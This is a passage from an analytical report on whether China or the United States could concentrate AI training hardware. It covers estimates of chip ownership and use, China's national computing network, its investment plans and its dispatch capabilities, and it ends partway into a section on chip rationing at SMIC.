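# Compute centralisation in China and the United States: whether a state can concentrate AI training hardware and what it would take

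## What concentrating AI hardware means and who holds it now

Compute is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, need enormous amounts of it. In both China and the United States, the chips belong to many companies, sit in many places and do many kinds of work. Compute centralisation means putting them under the control of fewer organisations or, in the extreme case, a single authority that could use them all for one task. Whether a government could do that depends partly on how the hardware works and partly on who holds it now.

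### Chips, training runs and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of them. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called the TPU and Trainium, and the largest maker in China is Huawei, with its Ascend series. An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands or hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with the power supply, cooling and networking they need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that this extra equipment brings a data centre's power draw to roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

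An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, chips process huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the parameters a little at each step until the model performs well, which often takes months. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work for them.

Inference is easy to spread across sites, because one user's request occupies a small group of chips for a few seconds and the next request can go to a different building. Training is much harder to split up. At each step, every chip processes its own slice of the data, computes how the parameters should change, and exchanges the result with the other chips before the next step can start, so one slow link or broken chip can hold up all the rest. A lab also can't make do with a few chips by running them for longer, because a large model won't fit in their memory. Training a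 model with a trillion parameters takes something like 16 terabytes of memory, and an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes. It would therefore take about 200 H100s just to hold the model, and more to do a useful amount of work on it.

The amount of work in a training run follows from a short formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The peak rate is the number of operations per second that a chip can do on paper, and utilisation is the share of that peak which a real workload achieves, often about 40% in training. Take 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

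100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

A single H100 would need more than 27,000 years to do the same. Compute totals need a stated precision because the H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 8-bit precision, the same chips would perform 6.8 × 10^26 operations over the same 100 days if utilisation held up, so comparing a 16-bit total with an 8-bit one introduces a factor-of-two error.

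Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit ignores memory and networking, which can matter more than arithmetic when a chip is serving users. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for one demanding kind of inference grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, so H100e is a tolerable unit for estimating how large a training run a state could mount.

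### Four degrees of concentration

A government that wanted a very large training run would need some control over the chips, and there are four degrees of control. Ownership means that one holder has title to the hardware, as a state would if it bought a cloud company outright. Allocation means that one authority decides who gets chips, whoever owns them, as when a ministry rations a year's supply among twenty firms. Scheduling means that one dispatcher assigns jobs to machines, much as the software at a university computing centre sends jobs from fifty research groups to whichever processors are free. A single run means that the chips all train one model together.

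Discussions of "national compute" often conflate these. Owning chips does not by itself free them for a new purpose. A state that bought Google, for example, would own about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it would also take over contracts to rent much of that compute to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and the other half is split between the AI lab Google DeepMind and uses such as recommendation systems.

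If the rationing ministry grants 50,000 chips to each of twenty firms, it has allocated a million chips but created twenty separate fleets, each with its own queue, software and priorities. A common dispatcher would let the state fill idle machines and favour urgent jobs across all twenty. But those could be thousands of small, unrelated jobs, and sharing a queue doesn't provide fast cable between the firms' buildings. Combining the fleets for a single run is an engineering problem that decrees can help solve only indirectly.

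The degrees of concentration don't have to be reached in order. Frontier labs routinely reach the last, a single training run across all the hardware, without the first, ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. A tenant with exclusive use of a well-connected site can train one model on all of it. A state therefore doesn't need to nationalise chips to use them for a single run, and nationalising them wouldn't be enough to make one possible.

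### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Nobody publishes a census of AI chips, so Epoch AI relies mainly on financial data. It estimates the number sold from chip sellers' reported revenue and its own estimates of each chip type's price in each quarter. To divide the chips among buyers, it uses Nvidia's repeated disclosures that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, along with financial analysts' estimates of individual companies' shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Epoch AI checks such figures against each company's capital spending and adjusts them. It raised Meta's share for 2025, for instance, because Meta's spending had grown too fast to fit the earlier estimate. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and counts Huawei's as Chinese. Epoch AI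 then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing each uncertain input from a plausible range, and reports the median result with a 90% interval.

These estimates are more reliable for some companies than others. CoreWeave, a cloud firm, discloses a lot about itself, and its estimated chip count implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. Google and Amazon disclose much less and use both purchased chips and their own, so their totals depend more on analysts' judgement.

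By these estimates, the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 5 million H100e, mostly in TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, CoreWeave about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000.

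Few of the large owners are governments. In Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a separate dataset of known installations, the private sector's share of computing power rises from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In May 2025 the most powerful public machine on record, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. No government, including that of the United States, could carry out a frontier training run today using only the machines it already has.

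Sold chips also take time to enter use, because servers must be assembled, delivered and installed. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if that takes one quarter, and closer to 12 million if it takes two.

Use is a separate matter from ownership, and Epoch AI's estimates of it are more tentative. The best evidence concerns OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Knowing roughly which chips were on sale when, one can convert power into chips. For the others, the evidence is a mixture of filings, press reports and analysis of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference together:

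| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for the first two overlap so much that their order means little. DeepMind's interval is especially wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips.

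The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the hardware in operation if 16 million H100e were running, and about half if only 12 million were. So a government that took control of all five labs would still not control about half or more of the world's working AI chips, which are used for advertising, recommendation, smaller models and other companies' products. Most of the labs' own chips are not training the next big model either. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and serving around a billion users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even within a single firm, concentrating hardware on one run therefore means taking it from customers or researchers.

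These figures date quickly. Epoch AI's published ownership series stops at the fourth quarter of 2025. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New sales each quarter have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Extrapolating either rate would put the stock above 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, double the compute of the quarter before.

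### How much of it is in China

Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 5% to about 15%. They differ mostly because their authors counted different things at different times.

The low figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned "just over 5%" of the compute sold in recent years, a share that had been falling. People often convert this to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's announcement gives only the percentage, but two calculations support the number. 5% of 20 million is 1 million, and adding Epoch AI's median of 400,000 H100e for Nvidia chips sold officially to China to the roughly 700,000 in its data on Huawei's output gives 1.1 million. "China" here means companies based in the mainland, not the Chinese government, which would have to acquire these chips by one of the routes above, like any other state.

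The 15% figure is older. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the dataset behind it, which listed individual clusters of chips by the country where they were located. On that basis, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the total and China at 15% as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but describes the overall distribution as broadly representative. That may be right, but with at least four-fifths of the hardware missing, uneven disclosure could have pushed China's share in either direction. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data in their own charts, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they included only verified systems. China's share would still be too high if American companies left out an even larger proportion of their hardware.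 Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, and there is no good reason to keep quoting 15% as the current figure.

A third method uses trade records to trace advanced AI chips, nearly all of which pass through Taiwan for packaging. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, though it wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington. China's share by number is nearly twice its share by computing power because Chinese buyers have had to make do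 with weaker chips. The extreme case is Nvidia's H20, a model cut down to comply with American export rules. About 1.5 million H20s amount to about 224,000 H100e.

Why 10% by location and 5% by ownership? Different dates account for some of it, but the larger reason is probably that official sales leave things out. The fullest attempt to fill the gaps is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, which tries to count every chip Chinese companies can use by any means. It arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Set beside Epoch AI's figures, in H100e:

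| Source of compute | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | about 420,000 | about 460,000 |
| Huawei chips | about 700,000 | about 700,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | not counted | about 204,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (estimated separately) | 452,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | not counted | 1,026,000 |

The smaller makers are the least contentious addition. Alibaba's chip arm T-Head has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000, with five others well behind. Together the nine makers have sold about 1.2 million chips, which amount to barely 200,000 H100e. This figure and the one for Huawei may both be too high, because the conversion assumes the makers' specifications are accurate.

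Smuggling is far harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100e, and scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Half of the 282,000 comes from a single American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, and most of the allegations remain unproved in court. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market dealers whom reporters have found by the volumes they seem to handle. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. It bases that rate on evidence about tax evasion and corporate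 fraud, which is weak support for an estimate of chip smuggling.

Other evidence suggests that the trade is not small. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of just over $3 billion is consistent with smuggled chips. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million H100e at the roughly 1,470 watts per H100 that Epoch AI derives from CoreWeave's filings, and more if many of them are newer Blackwell chips. This figure is a year more recent than Epoch AI's estimate and falls in the upper half of that estimate's interval.

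Chips rented abroad make up the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the shakiest. Chinese companies use data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere over the network, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Johor in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's range for all such access is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. It may grow quickly: ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, has remote access alone rising from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (That this matches ChinaTalk's total for everything is a coincidence.)

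ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs could use this rented hardware for large-scale training, because signals are delayed over long distances. A reader objected in the comments, and the objection looks right, because training needs fast links among the chips, and a cluster in Johor can have those however far away its users are. A better reason to leave rented chips out of China's total is that they belong to someone else and are located abroad. They are also already counted in the holdings of companies such as Oracle, so adding them to China's total without subtracting them there counts them twice. A count by location would place more than a third of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million outside China, so although that total is 14% of the 20 million sold, it supports the old 15% figure less than it seems to.

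Excluding the rented chips, the pool within Beijing's physical reach at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100e: 1.1 million from official sales and Huawei, perhaps 660,000 smuggled, and 200,000 from the smaller makers. If the whole pool worked as one machine for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the training formula gives about 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, twenty times the example with 100,000 H100s. The chips are not combined in this way. They come from Nvidia, Huawei and a dozen other makers, and they are spread across many owners and sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that even Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

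## China's national computing network

The national integrated computing power network is Beijing's main effort to connect the scattered chips within its reach. Officials compare it with the electricity grid: a hospital or a start-up would draw computing power from wherever it is cheap or idle, without needing to know which data centre supplies it. A power grid also has a dispatcher, and the network's usefulness for a very large training run depends on whether it has one too. The network began as a more modest effort to get data centres built in the right provinces.

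### From "East Data, West Computing" to the six networks

Most of China's demand for computing comes from the east, while the cheap land, cool weather and renewable power are in the west. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank, traces the idea of moving the work west to a 2020 plan by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body. A pilot in the city of Lanzhou followed that September. On 17 February 2022 the government launched the full programme, "East Data, West Computing", with eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters within them. Four of the hubs cover the populous regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, were meant to take over some of their work. Earlier megaprojects had similarly moved water, gas and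 electricity across the country.

The next step was to link the sites. A plan reported by CGTN (2025), the international arm of the state broadcaster, set a 2028 target for connecting standardised public computing resources in a national network that can detect spare capacity in real time. On 28 April 2026, the Politburo listed computing among six kinds of infrastructure that should get more planning and investment, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics. State media call these the "six networks". Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives the current layout as "8+10+3", which stands for the original eight hubs and ten clusters plus three zones for planning data centres and power supply together.

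The decision gave computing higher priority for money, land and electricity, but it gave no ministry control over chips that companies already own. When the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, presented the network in June, she said market forces would play the decisive role and the commission would coordinate and guide, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

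### Who runs it

The NDRC chooses the hubs, reviews projects and is preparing a plan for each of the six networks. It also brings the other parties together. At a recent meeting, it got two grid companies, three telecom carriers and a group of computing firms to set up a common coordination mechanism, according to *你中有我、我中有你* (央视网, 2026), a report by the state broadcaster's website. The National Data Administration, a bureau founded in 2023, handles much of the daily coordination and wants to track the country's computing capacity in real time. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecom industry, publishes statistics on computing capacity and sets targets for it.

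Three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, largely build and operate the network. They own the long-distance cables and many of the data centres. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. At the 1,470 watts per H100 used earlier, that would power almost 5 million H100e. The total would be lower with less efficient Chinese chips, and contracted capacity may be far from operational.

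Provincial and city governments supply land and subsidies, and several run their own computing platforms. In Gansu, Ningxia, Guizhou and the Yangtze delta, provincial officials head the groups in charge of construction. Hanso lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance among the hubs' private investors, along with Amazon's cloud division in Ningxia. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies are in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The hubs therefore concentrate hardware geographically without concentrating its ownership. By the end of March 2026, they held over 80% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a *People's Daily* article reposted by the Hunan provincial government.

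### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the blueprint, and state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites. The Next Web's summary of the reporting, *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), adds that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including chips, and that the sites would form one linked grid by 2028. Most of the money would come from sovereign debt, including ultra-long-term special government bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital supplying the rest. The total excludes separate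 spending by Alibaba, Tencent and other private firms, and Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the plan was at an early stage.

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, points out in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had given the same sum in January 2025, when the NDRC, the data bureau and MIIT issued joint guidelines on data infrastructure. It also considers the sum small, at about $60 billion a year compared with $760 billion of capital spending by the American hyperscalers in 2026.

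Trivium is right about the scale and mostly right about the novelty, although Hanso found the same type of bond in the data bureau's January 2025 account of the financing, and the 2028 date had been public since at least May 2025. But the two sums may not cover the same things. In 2025 officials projected that the build-out would drive 2 trillion yuan of total investment, which normally includes non-state money, whereas Bloomberg described spending financed mostly by the state. The *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, are largely about making data findable in a single national catalogue. They do not say which ministries would carry out the work. The requirement for 80% domestic technology looks new, and it matters more than the money for a state that wants compute quickly, because it ties the network's growth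 to what Chinese chip factories can produce.

Two larger sums followed in September. MIIT's five-year plan for its sector forecasts 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of cumulative investment in information infrastructure by 2030. This covers mobile base stations, communication networks and satellite links as well as data centres (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026, *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*). A few days later Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division at the NDRC's State Information Center, put new direct investment in the computing network alone at 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030. *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (*People's Daily*, 2026) gives his figure without a breakdown.

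| Sum (yuan) | Given by | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | Officials, January 2025 | All investment driven by data infrastructure, five years |
| 2 trillion | Bloomberg's sources, June 2026 | Linked data centres, mostly state-financed, five years |
| 3.8 trillion | MIIT, September 2026 | All information infrastructure, to 2030 |
| 4 trillion | Guo Mingjun, September 2026 | Computing network, 2026–2030 |

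The last two figures must use different definitions, because otherwise one part of the infrastructure would cost more than the whole. Guo may be counting private companies or power supply that MIIT leaves out. Even his figure comes to only about $120 billion a year. That would still be much faster than before. By June 2024, more than two years into East Data, West Computing, direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan.

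### What 2,185 EFLOPS amounts to

MIIT measures the programme's progress in EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity", the capacity of AI chips rather than ordinary processors. It reported 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, and the blueprint sets a target of 9,800 for 2030. The numerical precision is not specified for either figure.

Sixteen-bit arithmetic is the most reasonable assumption. It is a standard format for AI work, and Ningxia's published AI figures use it. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, so at the H100's 16-bit rate:

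2,185 × 10^18 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.2 million H100e

9,800 × 10^18 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 million H100e

If the ministry meant 8-bit arithmetic, both results would halve, to 1.1 million and 5 million. It can't have meant 32-bit arithmetic, although older national totals used it, such as the 268 EFLOPS that Hanso cites for September 2024. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so China would have had the equivalent of 33 million H100s in June, well over the 20 million that the industry had sold worldwide as of six months earlier.

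Epoch AI's own conversion uses 8-bit rates, but this makes little difference here because most of these chips gain as much speed from switching to 8 bits as the H100 does.

The independent counts are for the end of 2025, so comparing them with the official total requires an estimate for that date. A rise of 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, and the figure for March 2026 was 1,882. Interpolating between those gives 1,400 to 1,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or about 1.4 to 1.5 million H100e if the official figures are 16-bit. That falls between the count of 1.1 million, which covers official Nvidia sales and Huawei's output, and the count of 2 million, which also includes smuggled chips and smaller makers. If the official figures are 8-bit, the total is only about 0.7 million H100e, too few even for the legal chips unless the ministry misses a lot of private hardware.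 This weakly supports the 16-bit assumption.

The remaining gap has several likely causes. Epoch AI counts chips sold, whereas MIIT counts capacity already built, which should include older chips and chips from small Chinese makers but excludes chips still in warehouses. Operators have little reason to tell a ministry about smuggled servers. Because local officials compete to host large clusters, operators also have an incentive to quote the highest peak rate on a data sheet. Chip makers often advertise a rate that is double the normal one but valid only for specially arranged data.

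Some regional figures look unreliable. The 2024 capacities that Hanso gathered for the hubs add up to about 278 EFLOPS, even without figures for Beijing or most of the Yangtze delta. The national total a few months earlier was 268 EFLOPS at 32 bits, so some of the local numbers must be at a different precision, or wrong. More recently, *Yicai* (2026), in *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案*, described a data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia as the world's largest single AI computing centre. It reported a capacity of "a million P", or 1,000 EFLOPS, and a power supply of 160 megawatts. At 16 bits, 1,000 EFLOPS is about a million H100e, which would draw some 1.5 gigawatts. Even with Nvidia's chips, the site's power could run barely a ninth of that. Presumably the capacity figure is for a later phase, or the precision is very low. Including it at face value would raise the national total by nearly half.

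China's installed stock in mid-2026 is therefore plausibly 2.2 million H100e, within a wide margin. The 2030 target is less credible as a forecast, because MIIT has probably chosen a number it is sure to beat. Going from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS in four and a half years requires growth of about 40% a year. At the past year's pace, China would reach the target around the end of 2027, although the pace will also depend on the supply of domestic chips.

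### Idle racks and the case for a grid

The network's promoters begin by arguing that China wastes computing capacity. They say that demand peaks at different hours in different industries, that capacity is in the wrong places, and that local governments built for themselves, leaving what Xinhua (2026), in *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, calls "islands of computing power". Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and is the programme's best-known engineer, compares sharing computing capacity to a power station selling its surplus to another region over the grid. At the Zhengzhou core node of a related project, the national supercomputing internet, an executive of the computer maker Sugon told Xinhua that spreading jobs across centres had raised utilisation from under 50% to full load. An entrepreneur in Chengdu told *People's Daily* that renting remote capacity had halved his costs. The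 executive and the entrepreneur both had something to gain from the publicity, but neither account is implausible.

In 2025 the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, an industry body, reported that customers were using only 34–41% of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, according to Hanso's summary. Many centres in western China were storing data instead of processing it. Later that year Reuters found centres running at 20–30% of capacity. Builders had assumed that state companies and government agencies would buy the computing power, but they mostly hadn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. More than 100 projects had collapsed in the preceding 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

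Critics inside China blamed the incentives. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that some local governments had rushed into building without a plan for who would use the facilities. Subsidies rewarded construction, and property investors with few better options joined in. The NDRC responded by reviewing the sector. It banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and required purchase contracts and a minimum level of use for larger ones. Zhongwei began paying builders only after they had found a client and installed the equipment.

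Those measures limit who may build, so they are an early and fairly blunt form of allocation. They have not ended local ambitions. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (October 2026) praised an AI computing centre in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei that has plenty of hydropower but, by Xinhua's own description, limited science and higher education.

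The idle racks are unlikely to provide a government with much spare training capacity, because a rack is only a cabinet and an empty one contains no chips. Demand has also since caught up in at least some places. Daily use of AI models in China passed 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level two years earlier. China Mobile's planner in Ningxia told the state broadcaster that the company had completed all the construction planned for 2026–2030 within the first year and was redrafting the plan to include 60 new data centres.

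The more lasting criticism is of the grid analogy, because computing power is not interchangeable the way electricity is. A program written for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's CUDA software won't run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a different system called CANN, until somebody adapts it. The Beijing association found tasks that western centres could not run, including jobs that needed AI chips but arrived at sites with only ordinary processors. It partly blamed a lack of national technical guidance. A standards committee has since issued nine technical documents, which help with describing and connecting different machines but do not let one chip run code written for another.

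A private 1-gigabit-per-second link between east and west cost about 160,000 yuan a month in 2025, which for some tasks was three-quarters of the total bill. Data from Qingyang also took a detour, going west to Lanzhou before heading to the coast. The government has worked to improve these connections, and by the end of 2025 there were 145 trunk cables around the hubs. Signals from every province reached the hubs within 20 milliseconds, a standard that many western sites had previously missed. That is fast enough for most users, but it does little for training across sites, which requires far more bandwidth. A 1-gigabit line would need over four hours to carry one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

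### Scheduler or broker

Officials say the network already provides monitoring and *diaodu* nationwide. English-language state media translate *diaodu* as "scheduling", "dispatch" or "coordination", which mean quite different things. In this report, a scheduler can place a job on a machine, hold other jobs back and make room, whereas a broker only introduces a customer to a supplier.

The national platforms do three jobs, the first of which is monitoring. A test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory displays the location, workload and utilisation of AI computing centres in real time and, according to a translated news item on the brokerage site Webull, supplies its database to the National Data Administration. In June 2026 it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 1.4 million H100e at 16 bits and 72% of the national total. By September *People's Daily* was giving the share as "over 60%". Coverage may not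 have grown while construction continued, since 1,370 EFLOPS is 63% of the new total of 2,185. Even so, the Chinese government can look up information about most of its domestic hardware that Epoch AI has to infer from company accounts.

The second is a marketplace, the national computing service platform, which links provincial platforms in 31 regions. MIIT's announcements describe this platform, which appears to be separate from the one in Shenzhen. More than 200 providers use it to offer over 2,000 computing products and some 300 large models to about 10,000 business users. MIIT is also promoting "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms.

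Dispatch is the third, and there is less evidence for it. Xinhua describes a centre near Chengdu where staff match a technology company's urgent training request to idle machines. The operator has put about 10,000 PFLOPS on the regional platform, or roughly 10,000 H100e. China Mobile's Hubei branch places jobs across its own data centres in the province and some idle machines belonging to others. In both cases a dispatcher assigns work, but only to hardware whose owners have chosen to make it available.

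In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen describes three stages for the national system. The first, pooling information about resources, was about 70% done in July. In the second, over the following five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, within a company or between firms that have agreed to cooperate. Jobs would move freely among providers, without the user knowing where they run, only in the third stage, which could take one or two decades.

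Others close to the work are also cautious. Li Chao of the NDRC acknowledged in June that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch still needed a breakthrough (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*). Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told *People's Daily* that the network's purpose was to match supply with demand. He thought it still had to be worked out in practice whether there would be a single dispatcher and how the participants would split the proceeds. More than twenty separate dispatch organisations have joined the trial platform.

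The network is a broker at the national level on the scale of four degrees of concentration, with scheduling taking place inside individual companies and regions. It does not change who owns the chips. The state allocates computing capacity mainly before construction, by choosing hubs and approving projects.

### Finding room for one large run

A single training run on 100,000 H100e would take about 7% of the capacity the platform monitors, but no official description of the network mentions a way to reserve machines in bulk or remove the jobs already on them. Combining spare capacity from many listings would also produce many small clusters, while a training run needs closely connected chips. A site the size of the one near Chengdu would supply only a tenth of the 100,000 H100e. The head of the network's standards group has used large-model training as an example of work that can "wait in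 line" behind urgent tasks such as remote surgery. He was talking about tolerance for delay, not importance, but a system that sends training wherever there is spare capacity does not clear other jobs to make room for it.

The state would do better to use a single large site than the national platform. MIIT's blueprint calls for clusters of 10,000 chips and of more than 100,000, according to *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发 多个热门赛道迎利好* (*Shanghai Securities News*, 2026). *People's Daily* reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips is already running at Zhengzhou. It serves 26 fields, including new materials and drug research, so a single training run would have to displace all those users. The carriers' campuses are the other obvious candidates. The state is the carriers' controlling owner and can put pressure on their managers in a way it can't with a foreign cloud company, though the carriers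 also have contracts with customers.

The most prominent attempt to put a lot of hardware in one place is at Wuhu, on the Yangtze west of Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes a 760-acre island of rice fields planned as a "data island" for Huawei and the three state carriers. The project is reportedly worth $37 billion. The city offers to pay up to 30% of the cost of AI chips, using a financial incentive to influence where hardware goes, while the central government uses mandatory procurement orders.

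According to Hanso's compilation, Wuhu's official target is only 45 EFLOPS by 2027. At 16-bit precision, that is about 45,000 H100e. If the $37 billion bought only that much, each H100e would cost some $800,000, many times what such a chip and its share of the building should cost. The target probably predates the spending plans or uses a different precision, and nobody outside the project can say with confidence how much compute the island will hold.

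With four operators side by side on about three square kilometres, distance would hardly matter at Wuhu. The operators would still have to join their networks and agree on hardware, but this is a smaller problem because Huawei is one of the four and the others are likely to use its chips. However, planners want Wuhu for inference, to give fast answers to users in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing, and they intend the remote western centres to take on more of the training.

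## How Beijing directs chip supplies

China's computing network gives the government little power over machines that are already busy. The government has more influence earlier, when a factory or an importer decides whose order to fill. A state can allocate chips at that point without owning any data centres. Since 2025, Chinese officials have reportedly done so at the country's main AI chip factory, in public procurement and at the border.

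### Rationing at SMIC

Most of China's AI chip companies design their chips but pay a foundry to make them. The most important domestic foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which is China's only foundry in the 7-nanometre class, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Smaller numbers denote newer manufacturing processes, and most leading AI chips need a process of 7 nanometres or less.

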